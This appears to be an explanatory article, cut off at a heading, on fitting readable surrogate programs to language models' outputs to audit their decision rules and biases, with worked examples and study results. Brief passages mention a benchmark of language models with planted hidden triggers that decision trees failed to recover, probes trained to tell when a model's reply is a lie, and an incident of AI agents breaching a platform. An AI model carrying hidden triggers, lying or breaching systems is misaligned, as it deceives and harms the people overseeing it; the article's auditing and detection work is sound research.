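# Using surrogate programs to reveal the biases and decision rules of deployed language models

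## Surrogate programs and the models they describe

A surrogate program is a short piece of readable code, or an equally short rule, scorecard or decision tree, that reproduces the answers of a much larger system. Here that system is a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the model under study is usually called the target model. Users ask language models which product to buy or how high a patient's risk is, but most users cannot inspect what produces the answer. A surrogate program gives them a short, readable guess at how the answers depend on the question. If the guess holds up, it can reveal mistakes that recur under the same conditions, or a dependence on something that should not affect the answer.

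### What comes back from a query

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for each possible next token. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) writes this as a function $f_\theta: V^* \to \Delta(V)$, where $V^*$ is the set of token sequences, $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary $V$, and $\theta$ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a stop token.

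The probabilities come from raw scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, the chance of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. Near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins. At higher values the same question can bring different answers. Some of the variation is unintended: Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and watched the probabilities themselves drift around their averages. One cause is that providers process several users' requests together, and the requests affect one another slightly.

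A language model's decision rules can't be read directly from its weights. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights, and they use the same ones to answer questions about hotels, kidneys and French grammar. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, call it practically impossible to identify what knowledge an individual weight encodes.

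Access to a model's weights may improve a surrogate less than one would expect. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write surrogates for models that predict how stroke patients fare. For two neural networks, it worked once with queries alone and once with the weights as well. The mean $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation in a model's output the surrogate reproduces (1 is perfect), was 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 with the weights as well. The networks were tiny, with 25 inputs, so the result applies only loosely to language models, though weights seem unlikely to become easier to read as their number grows.

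Most outsiders have only query access to a deployed model, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights or the activity inside the network. In the strictest version, which *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adopts, the experimenter controls the prompt and sees only the text that comes back. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also gives 20 as a common maximum among commercial services.

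Without those numbers, an experimenter has to ask the same question repeatedly. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), the software could restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to two answer labels and draw choices directly from the labels' probabilities, but it had to send each prompt to closed models ten times. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If a model picks a certain hotel 70% of the time, the estimated share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

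A provider can put its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text and add documents that its software retrieves. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator limited to inputs and outputs can see these only if the company cooperates. A surrogate fitted to those inputs and outputs therefore describes the whole service, including any hidden instructions. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that some providers show this reasoning in full, some show a summary, and some keep it in a form outsiders cannot read.

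The terms for levels of access are unsettled. "Black-box" access usually means querying. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, including log probabilities, whereas *AI Forensics* uses it for access to logs and system prompts but not the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats querying as the minimum for an outside audit, but auditors do not always get it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the three outside researchers who investigated could not query the main model involved.

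### A surrogate in five lines

Suppose a travel site uses a language model to recommend one hotel from a list. Somebody sends it several hundred lists, varies the prices, ratings and order at random, records each pick, and ends up with this:

```python
def recommend(hotels):
    affordable = [h for h in hotels if h.price <= 150]
    if not affordable:
        return min(hotels, key=lambda h: h.price)
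    return max(affordable, key=lambda h: (h.rating, -h.position))
```

The site and the numbers are invented. The program considers only hotels that cost 150 or less and picks the one with the best guest rating. If two tie, it picks the one nearer the top of the list. If no hotel costs 150 or less, it picks the cheapest. Price, rating and position are the features, meaning named properties of the input that a rule may use. The code leaves out all other properties on the page, such as the brand or the distance to the station. Leaving them out implies that they don't affect the model's choice, which may be false.

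A traveller can read these five lines and object to a specific rule, which nobody can do with a billion weights. The price limit might seem sensible and the tie-break much less so, especially if hotels pay for their place on the list. The surrogate also predicts which hotel the target model will pick from a new list. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two picks agree. Accuracy instead compares outputs with an outside standard of correctness, so a surrogate that reproduces all of the model's outputs, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but not perfect accuracy.

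Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, describe the general method as training a transparent model on the output of an opaque one, and they warn that the two models remain distinct. Han and colleagues used a linear equation as the surrogate. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 known risk factors, asked three language models from 2023 and 2024 for each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, repeated this ten times, and fitted the equation to the answers. The weight on waist-hip ratio was 9.3 times as large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

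Another of their experiments, on kidney function, illustrates the warning. The language models' estimates bunched around particular values, while the fitted equations gave a smooth spread. The equations captured how the estimates changed with age or blood chemistry but missed the bunching, which was also part of the models' behaviour.

### Copies, self-explanations and circuits

Engineers often train a smaller neural network on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary query access is enough to distill even frontier models. The smaller network may match the hotel recommender far better than five lines of code, but it is just as unreadable as the original, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the recommender uses prices.

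The difference between a copy and a surrogate is a matter of degree. The surrogates in Liu and Yang's experiment had a median of 128 terms. A person can read any single term but probably couldn't hold the whole formula in mind. Code isn't necessarily understandable either. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports a chess model that uses up to 50,000 lines of machine-written code to compute its features.

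One could also ask the recommender why it chose the hotel. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the standard methods. The prompt includes a request such as "Explain your answer", and the model returns a reason along with its choice. But the model generates this reason token by token, like the rest of its output, and no step in that process checks it against the computation that led to the pick. The explanation can still be useful, because somebody can turn it into code and test it like any other candidate. If the code fails to predict the model's picks, the explanation was wrong about the behaviour.

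A third related field is the study of circuits. Researchers with access to a model's weights can follow which parts of the network become active on a given input, change them, and see whether the answer changes. They do this to find the features and computations that cause the output. A surrogate built from queries cannot identify these, because two models that always give the same answers would get the same surrogate even if they computed those answers differently.

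Fitting a predictor to the network's internal activity is a halfway case. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. They gave the probes first the reply text, then word probabilities, then the activity of hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Adding that first hidden layer made the crucial difference. On kinds of lie absent from the probes' training, more access did not always help. In a separate task, estimating how differently small classifiers treat two groups, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than depth of access. This last result is encouraging for anyone limited to queries, since uneven treatment of groups is a pattern in outputs. Rules fitted to internal activity serve a different need, and their inputs are long lists of unnamed numbers, whereas a surrogate program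 uses named inputs such as "price".

### One case or every case

The hotel code is a global surrogate, meant to hold for any list the site might show. A local surrogate covers only one case and inputs close to it. *ReasonX* (2026) describes how to build both. For the global version, software collects the target's outputs over a whole data set and fits a small decision tree to them, at most three questions deep in the paper's example. For the local version, it generates variations on one input, has the target label them and fits the tree to those alone. The result is valid only for that input. For a traveller shown a hotel at 140, a local rule might be that the hotel would have lost the recommendation at any price above 150.

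*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of the same form for mortgages, predicting default if the credit score is at most 748 and the borrower is behind on payments. Whether one such rule can describe a whole model depends on how complicated the model is. Yuan and colleagues observe that a tree has to be deep and large to follow a complex model closely, which makes it too complicated for a person to read. A local rule stays readable because it covers fewer cases. It suits a customer who wants to contest one decision, but it is a poor guide to policy because the next case may depend on other factors.

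### From extracted trees to written programs

Surrogates are older than language models. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, a program that builds a decision tree by questioning a neural network. An ordinary tree-learning program divides its examples at every branch, so the lower branches rest on very few. Trepan gets around this by making up new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a branch and letting the network label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a split. At each step it extends the branch $n$ with the highest value of

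$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

that is, the share of inputs that arrive there times the share of those on which tree and network still disagree.

The trees had at most 15 internal branching points and agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four data sets, including one on votes in the US Congress and one on heart disease. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in 85.7%, so fidelity and accuracy can differ. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) credits the pair with pioneering tree extraction. Earlier methods for extracting rules from networks needed special architectures or made assumptions about the units inside. Trepan needed only the network's answers, so the same idea can be applied to a language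 model behind a paid interface.

Trepan's data came as tables, with between 13 and 64 named features per case, but a language model's prompt is free text with no columns. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) finds that extracting rules from language models still requires somebody to define the features first. In its benchmark of models with known, planted triggers, compact decision trees recovered none of the triggers exactly.

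Language models that write code have loosened this constraint because they can propose the features and the rule together. *Programmatic Representation Learning* describes FunSearch, a method in which a language model receives the outline of a function and writes candidate versions. A separate program scores them, and in later rounds the model revises earlier attempts using their scores.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ability to model wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how a coloured grid should change. A language model sees a correct program for the puzzle and one wrong answer, and proposes edits to a few lines. A computer runs each edited program and keeps it only if it yields exactly that wrong answer, so the check doesn't rely on the language model's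 judgement. On one half of the puzzles, this guided search reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong attempts, compared with 25.8% for a brute-force search through more than 16 million single-line changes.

Running the code does not show which candidate program is right. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each human error they could reproduce. They say a program represents the rule a person or machine may have applied, but does not describe how the solver arrived at that rule.

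Any surrogate program therefore raises two questions. Does it match the target model on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that weren't used to fit it? And does the match show why the model decides as it does? Once someone has chosen the inputs, the first can be answered by counting how often the program and the model agree. The second is harder to answer. The hotel rule, for example, uses guest ratings, but on a real site well-rated hotels would tend to have warmer descriptions too, so a model that responded only to the adjectives could give most of the same answers as the rule.

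## How a rule is recovered from a model's outputs

Recovering a rule from a language model involves several choices, each of which limits what the rule can contain. Tey and Jiang made all of these choices for a small case in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford. They described houses to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by cost, floor area and distance from a school, and asked whether to buy. From 100 queries, their method produced a short program that answers yes if the house costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and lies more than 0.2 (presumably miles) from the school, and no otherwise. The program matched Gemini's answers on 87% of held-out houses.

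### Inputs, features and answers

The first step is to choose the inputs. Tey and Jiang generated their houses at random so that size and price were unrelated. In real listings bigger houses cost more, so a model that used only size would seem to use price as well. The range of values also matters, because a price limit of 150,000 could not have shown up if every test house had cost less than 140,000.

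Next the experimenter picks the features the rule can use. A feature left out can never appear in the rule, however strongly the model responds to it. Suppose a busy street also counted against a house in Gemini's outputs. If the descriptions never mentioned the street, the rule would hold only for descriptions that omit it. If they mentioned it at random but the rule could not refer to it, its effect would look like noise and lower the rule's match with Gemini's outputs. It would be worse if the cheap houses were also on the busy streets, because the rule would then attribute the street's effect to price, and the finished rule would show no sign of the error.

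The answers must also be converted to yes or no, because Gemini replies in words and the rule returns only those two values. If software records a reply like "yes, if you have no children" as a yes, the condition is lost.

### Candidates, thresholds and the final test

Candidate rules come from a learning algorithm or from a second language model that reads the examples and writes code. Most contain adjustable numbers, such as the price limit, which the data may not determine precisely. Suppose the prices of 100 test houses are spread evenly from 100,000 to 600,000, and a quarter of the houses meet the other two conditions. Only those 25 houses can reveal the price limit, and their prices are about 20,000 apart, so a limit of 150,000 may fit no better than 145,000 or 155,000. The round number then probably comes from the model that wrote the code. The school condition also looks doubtful,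 since it rejects houses for being close to a school and may rest on very few of the 100 examples.

A long enough program can match any set of examples by listing them, so the experimenter has to weigh how well each rule matches the model's outputs against how complex it is. The experimenter then tests the selected rule on held-out inputs. This test is reliable only once, because using it to choose among several rules inflates the best score. On 100 held-out houses, a match rate of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If twenty rules were equally good but wrong about different houses, the best score among them would be about six points too high.

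### Trees, scorecards, sentences and programs

The language used to write the rules determines which patterns are easy to describe. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the house rule is a tree with three questions. Trees handle exceptions well, such as a rule that considers distance from the school only for large houses. They are poorly suited to trade-offs. If Gemini accepted an extra 10,000 in price for every extra 100 square feet, the boundary between yes and no would be a slanted line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase that needs a new question for every step.

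A weighted scorecard gives points for each feature, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. It can reproduce the slanted line with two weights, but the points for one feature can't depend on the value of another. If Gemini favored large houses near a school and small houses far from one, no scorecard with separate points for size and distance would fit. The experimenter could add "large and near" as a separate feature, but only after suspecting the pattern.

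Trees and scorecards need their features as columns of values, which ordinary text lacks. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences as features. In one of its tasks, predicting which headlines attract readers, one of the sentences is roughly that a surprising outcome makes people curious. A language model reads 20 labelled examples and proposes five sentences like this. For every training example, it then marks each sentence +1 if it favours one answer, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it doesn't apply. *RLIE* discards sentences that apply to fewer than a fifth of the examples.

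An ordinary logistic regression combines the marks. If $z_j(x)$ is the mark of sentence $j$ on text $x$, the probability of a positive answer is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j \beta_j z_j(x))}}$$

where the fitting sets the constant $b$ and the weights $\beta_j$. A penalty on large weights pushes the useless ones to zero. The software then picks the 20 examples with the largest errors and shows them to the language model along with the current sentences, and the model revises the sentences or adds new ones. The set never grows beyond ten, and the loop stops when the score on a separate validation set no longer improves.

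For headlines, RLIE ended up with three sentences. The one about surprise had a weight of 0.039, the one about relatable situations 0.005, and the one about urgency exactly zero. Leaving the constant aside, the surprise sentence determines the prediction whenever it applies, and relatability matters only when the surprise sentence doesn't apply. The predictions were right for 67% of headlines.

Yang and colleagues also gave the finished sentences back to a language model and had it weigh them instead of the regression. On a task of detecting AI-written text, the regression was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 89.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 using the same sentences. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy to 85.2% and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-Next, from 84.1% to 75.9%. These results suggest that it is better to leave the weighing to the regression.

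RLIE fits its sentences to true labels, such as whether a text really came from a machine. To describe a target model, an experimenter would replace those labels with the target's answers. The surrogate would then contain a second language model, which judges, for example, whether a headline is surprising. This second model could hide a bias. For example, the target might rate job applicants lower when their names sound foreign, and the judging model might do the same when it decides whether an applicant "sounds competent". A rule about competence would then match the target very well, but readers would not see that names played a part.

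Full programs can express all of this and more. A program can pick the best hotel from a list of any length, whereas a tree with fixed columns needs a column for every hotel's price. A program can also store information from one round to the next, while the other languages can use earlier rounds only if somebody supplies the history as features. However, a tree-learning algorithm can try every possible question at a branch, but nobody can try every possible program, so the search may always have missed a better one.

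### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

Repeated rock-paper-scissors needs that kind of memory, because a good player looks for patterns in the opponent's past moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict how people and language models play it. They worked at Google, and Gemini models were among those they studied. Their data on people came from an earlier psychology experiment in which 411 participants made 129,087 choices against 15 bots, in games of 300 rounds. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

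Seven of the bots followed a fixed pattern in 90% of rounds, such as moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other eight counted the player's habits to predict the next move, then played the move that would beat it. Wang and colleagues had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B) play 20 games against each bot, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. In each round, the model received the rules and the full history of the game and had to reply with only its move.

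The search used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, and started from a template that gives rock, paper and scissors equal chances. In the outer part of the search, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a parent program, a few earlier programs and their scores, and proposed edits to the parent. Each program takes the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the reward and anything it has stored from previous rounds, and returns probabilities for the player's next move.

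Gemini proposes the form of a rule, and the inner part of the search fits the numbers in it to find how well that form can do. A program may contain up to ten adjustable values, such as how fast the influence of old rounds fades or how strongly the player tends to repeat a move. Gradient descent, a standard method that improves numbers in small steps, sets these values to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. It starts again from up to ten random points in case it gets stuck.

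The measure of match is a normalised likelihood. If a program gave probability $p_t$ to the move the player actually made in round $t$, its score over $n$ rounds is the geometric mean

$$\ell = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

A program that always assigns each move a probability of one third scores 0.333. The program selected for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. The score differs from fidelity because it also rewards a program for spreading probability across the moves when the player is hard to predict.

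The search used only half of the games. For the final test, Wang and colleagues kept each program's form, refitted its numbers on part of the other half, and scored it on the rest. The test therefore checks whether the form of the rule, not a fixed set of numbers, carries over to new games.

### Trading match for simplicity

AlphaEvolve scored each program on its complexity as well as its match. The measure of complexity was Halstead effort, an old rule of thumb from software engineering for how hard a piece of code is to write and understand. It counts operators, such as "<" and "and", and operands, such as "cost" and "150000". With $\eta_1$ distinct operators, $\eta_2$ distinct operands, and totals of $N_1$ and $N_2$,

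$$V = (N_1+N_2)\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2), \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}, \qquad E = D \times V$$

$V$ measures the size of the code, $D$ its difficulty and $E$ the effort. The three conditions of the house rule use five operators, three of them distinct, and six operands, all distinct. This gives $V$ of about 35, $D$ of 1.5 and $E$ of about 52. Without the condition on the school, $E$ falls to about 29. The measure counts only symbols, so a program with meaningless variable names scores the same as one with helpful names.

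RLIE deals with complexity by subtracting a penalty, which means somebody or some procedure has to decide how large the penalty should be. Wang and colleagues instead kept every program that no other program beat on both counts, a set known as the Pareto frontier. Many programs on it matched the data about equally well but differed widely in complexity. From these they took the simplest one whose score on the held-out games was within 0.005 of the best:

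$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \{E(\phi) : \ell(\phi) > \ell_{\max} - 0.005\}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.005 is about 1% of the score, or 3% of what the program gains over random guessing. That seems a small loss in exchange for shorter code, but a feature of play that affects only a few rounds may add less than 0.005 to the score, and this rule will then remove it. A surrogate could lose a rare but serious bias in the same way.

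Wang and colleagues also used the held-out games to select programs. They ran the search three times, kept the program with the best held-out score, and used the same scores to find the simplest program. The published scores are therefore probably a little high, and a third set of games, not used for selection, would have shown by how much. In the one change of conditions they tried, multiplying all the payoffs by ten, the score of the Gemini 2.5 Flash program dropped from 0.491 to 0.462, still well above chance.

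### What the programs contained

A readable program could fit fairly well and still miss most of what is predictable about a player. To check for this, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from round to round and can pick up many kinds of pattern, on the same games. The best-matching AlphaEvolve programs did about as well as the networks on people and on GPT OSS 120B, and better on both Gemini models and GPT 5.1, so being readable did not make them less accurate here. The programs also beat a hand-built model from behavioural economics on all five sets of games. Wang and colleagues think the networks overfitted, or learned chance patterns in the training games. The networks were small, with 8 or 16 units per layer, so a larger one with more data might still find patterns that the programs miss.

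All five selected programs combine a value table, which records how well each move has worked, with an opponent model, which records what the opponent tends to do. The programs for the language models also learn from moves the player didn't make, by working out what those moves would have earned.

| Program for | Entries in value table | Opponent model | Learns from moves not made |
|---|---|---|---|
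| People | 27 | 3 | no |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 3 × 3 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 3 × 3 | yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 3 × 3 × 3 | yes |

An opponent model of size 3 records how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. Against the bot that cycles through the three moves, these frequencies all settle near a third, so they don't help predict its next move. A 3 × 3 model records which move follows which, so after some rounds it predicts paper after rock. A 3 × 3 × 3 model predicts each move from the previous two.

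The three models with the larger tables won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the bots with fixed patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger opponent models explain the higher win rates. The comparison supports this only in part. The program for people predicts the language models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs do, but it also lacks the learning from moves not made, so the opponent model may not explain the whole gap. An experimenter could separate the two effects by putting the 3 × 3 table into the program for people and refitting it.

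There is little evidence that GPT 5.1 looks back further than Gemini does. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 predict one another's games almost as well as their own, with a loss of 0 on Pro's games, 0.005 on Flash's and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. The evidence that people differ from all three models is much stronger.

The program for people is also an average across players. Most participants played a single game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of numbers to all of them. If some players track sequences and others repeat their favourite move, the resulting program could describe neither kind of player.

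The model that proposes the candidate programs also influences the result. Wang and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to write models of human behaviour and to draw on the scientific literature, in which value tables and opponent models are standard ideas. They checked the frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found value tables in nearly all programs and opponent models in most of those that matched well, which shows that their selection rule hadn't picked unusual programs. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of these programs, so the similarities among them could partly reflect its training data.

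The program selected for GPT OSS 120B may lack a feature that affected the model's play. The model's win rate fell as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it handles long histories poorly. The programs do not receive the prompt length or round number as inputs. A program could count rounds itself, but the selected one does not, so its rule omits the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues present all the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and leave open whether the models compute anything similar internally.

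### Planting a rule to test the method

The house rule disagrees with Gemini on 13% of houses, perhaps because the search missed a better rule, Gemini answers partly at random, or its behaviour has no short description. Tey and Jiang also asked Gemini to pick its favourite of two numbers. Their program always returned the second number and matched 72% of the answers, but nobody knows what a perfect method would have scored.

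A recovery method can be tested on a planted rule, a program that the experimenter writes and hides so that the method sees only its inputs and outputs. Because a short, deterministic program is known to reproduce the outputs exactly, any mismatch comes from the method or from the choice of examples. The experimenter can also compare the recovered code with the original to see which part went wrong, which isn't possible with a real language model because there is no original program.

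Tey and Jiang planted 11 programs for a model to recover, from simple arithmetic to decisions with many branches. They removed the function names and disguised the outputs, so that a well-known programming exercise returned "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma" instead of its usual words. A small code-writing model with 1.5 billion weights received examples and wrote eight candidate programs at a time. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Each candidate's reward was the share of examples it reproduced.

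They report perfect or near-perfect recovery on 9 of the 11 tasks. Five programs matched every held-out case. The other four scored between 0.87 and 0.96, so "near-perfect" includes a program that is wrong on 13% of inputs. Each score is the best from up to 100 training steps, which favours the method. A program with a perfect score may still be wrong on some inputs, because one that is wrong on 3% of them has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 random cases.

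The worst score, 0.52, was for a program that turns marks into letter grades. The method usually found the right structure, a chain of conditions, but got the thresholds wrong. For example, it set the boundary between A and B at 90, when the planted program had 93. Many American schools use 90, so the model may have filled in a familiar number. The 150,000 in the house rule may have the same source. The recovered program shows what kind of rule was at work, but it would give a student with 91 an A instead of a B.

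In a harder version, the method had to choose its own test inputs. A model with 8 billion weights had five turns to send inputs, see the outputs and revise its program. It matched 28% of cases on average before training and 61% after practice on 96 other programs. The trained model tried more boundary cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists. The average was 91% in the easier version, where the examples were supplied. Tey and Jiang think the gap measures how hard it is to choose good inputs. But the two versions also used different models and training, so the choice of inputs may explain only part of the gap.

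A good recovery method must be able to recover planted programs, but a method that can do so may still fail on language models, whose answers vary and may follow no short rule. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* reports a harder test of this kind, in which triggers were planted inside language models, and decision trees failed it.

### Paying for the queries

Recovering the house rule took about a hundred queries, while the rock-paper-scissors study used 90,000 per model, each query with a history of up to 299 rounds. LIME, a common local surrogate method from 2016, fits a simple equation to the model's answers on variations of one input, which gives each word or passage a weight. At 1,000 variations per input, explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries, which *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates would cost more than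 $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

One solution is to send most of the variations of an input to a cheap model, called a proxy, and use its answers to make the explanation instead of the expensive model's. This relies on different language models behaving alike on similar inputs, so the method includes two checks. The first, before the work starts, compares explanations made from each model for a sample of at most 50 inputs. The proxy passes if a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that its explanations predict the expensive model's answers at least 90% as well as explanations made from the expensive model itself. Later, as the second check, both models answer each new input once. If the answers agree, the software uses the proxy's explanation; otherwise, it sends all the variations to the expensive model.

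With GPT-4o as the target and LIME as the method, the best proxies cut the cost by a factor of 10.3 for judging the sentiment of film reviews, 12.4 for short factual answers and 4.8 for exam questions. Even with a free proxy, the cost for exam questions would fall only by a factor of 5.6, because the expensive model still has to handle the first check and every disagreement. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed the first check met the standard. With LIME, the check also rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the good proxies, which matters less when there are several cheap models to try.

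Even accepted explanations sometimes fail to predict the model's answers. On exam questions, explanations made from GPT-4o predicted its answers to the varied inputs 88% of the time, and the figure for a small Qwen model was 81%. Liu and colleagues expect explanations to match the model less closely on tasks that need difficult reasoning. The check on each new input is also fairly loose, since two models can both answer yes for the same house for different reasons and would then respond differently to a change in its price.

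A proxy model may not share the target model's peculiarities, which is a serious limit when a surrogate program is meant to reveal them. Liu and colleagues used their proxies to weight parts of a prompt, and a general likeness between models may be enough for that. A cheap proxy could still help to debug the prompts and discard features that seem to have no effect, though it might discard one that matters only to the target. The final fitting and the held-out test need the target model's own answers.

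## Fidelity: how closely a rule matches the model

The held-out test usually ends in one number, the fidelity of the surrogate. For a surrogate $S$, a target model $M$ and $N$ held-out inputs,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=M(x_i)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers to input $x_i$ match and 0 if they don't. Accuracy has the same form, with the correct answer $y_i$ in place of $M(x_i)$.

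A surrogate loses fidelity whenever it disagrees with the model, even if the surrogate is right and the model is wrong. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a surrogate to a model that labels tweets as positive or negative. The model was right on 543 of 600 test tweets. The surrogate disagreed with it on 94 tweets, of which the model got 76 right and the surrogate 18. The surrogate's fidelity was therefore 84.3% and its accuracy 80.8%. The 18 corrections would be useful to somebody sorting tweets, but they count as errors when the goal is to describe the model.

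High fidelity can also mean very little, as three invented cases show.

### A rule that always gives the same answer

Suppose a moderation model calls 95% of posts harmless. A program that always returns "harmless" has a fidelity of 95%, but it doesn't show what makes the model call a post harmful. A surrogate for this model has to exceed 95% to be useful, and one that reaches 96% has only reduced the disagreement by a fifth, from 5% of posts to 4%.

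Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from research on human raters, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For the program that always returns "harmless", both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.95, so kappa is zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed kappa between human labels and the verdicts of 21 language model judges, which grade or compare texts. Their figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but kappa is calculated the same way. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with 82.9% of the labels, which gives a kappa of only 0.62.

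The baseline depends on the target model's own answers. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts still has a high baseline if the model calls nearly all of them harmless. An experimenter can instead pick test posts so that the model gives each answer equally often, but fidelity is then measured on that selection rather than on ordinary traffic.

### The 300 rejected applicants

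Suppose a lender's model decides on 10,000 loan applications. It approves people whose income is at least three times their repayments, except that it rejects all 300 applicants who recently moved from abroad, even though they all meet the income test. A surrogate that contains only the income test matches the model on the other 9,700 applications, so its fidelity is 97% even though it leaves out the model's bias against recent arrivals.

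Kappa doesn't reveal the problem. If the model approves 5,000 of the 9,700, always giving the same answer would match it only 50% of the time, and the surrogate's kappa is 0.94. But its fidelity within the group of 300 is zero. The surrogate approves all 300 newcomers, all of whom the model rejects, and about 52% of everybody else, so an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the lender favours newcomers.

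Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a general version of this. Code an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let $\text{gap}$ be the approval rate inside the group minus the rate outside it. Then

$$\text{gap}_S-\text{gap}_M = \overline{(S-M)}_{\text{inside}}-\overline{(S-M)}_{\text{outside}}$$

where the bars are averages. For the lender, the surrogate's gap is +48 points and the model's is −52. The difference is 100 points because the surrogate errs by +1 on every newcomer and by 0 on everybody else. Overall fidelity does not appear in the equation. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel: a surrogate that wrongly approves ten newcomers and wrongly rejects ten others reports the right approval rate for the group but is wrong about twenty people.

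Balagopalan and colleagues measured such gaps in fidelity between groups on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The largest gap for a surrogate of a whole model occurred with a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam. An additive equation matched the network 13.5 percentage points less often for one racial group than on average, and a decision tree matched it 11.5 points less often. Outside the bar-exam data, no gap of this kind exceeded 1.5 points. The target models were small and worked on tables, not text, but two findings still matter for anyone fitting a short rule to a language model: the group with the worst match wasn't always the smallest, and trees with fewer features sometimes had larger gaps.

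A random test sample may not reveal the lender's fault. Newcomers make up 3% of applicants, so a sample of 100 will include about three on average, and there is about a one in twenty chance that it will include none. An auditor who suspects a particular group can test more of its members. Otherwise, the auditor can read through the disagreements for something they have in common.

### A model that disagrees with itself

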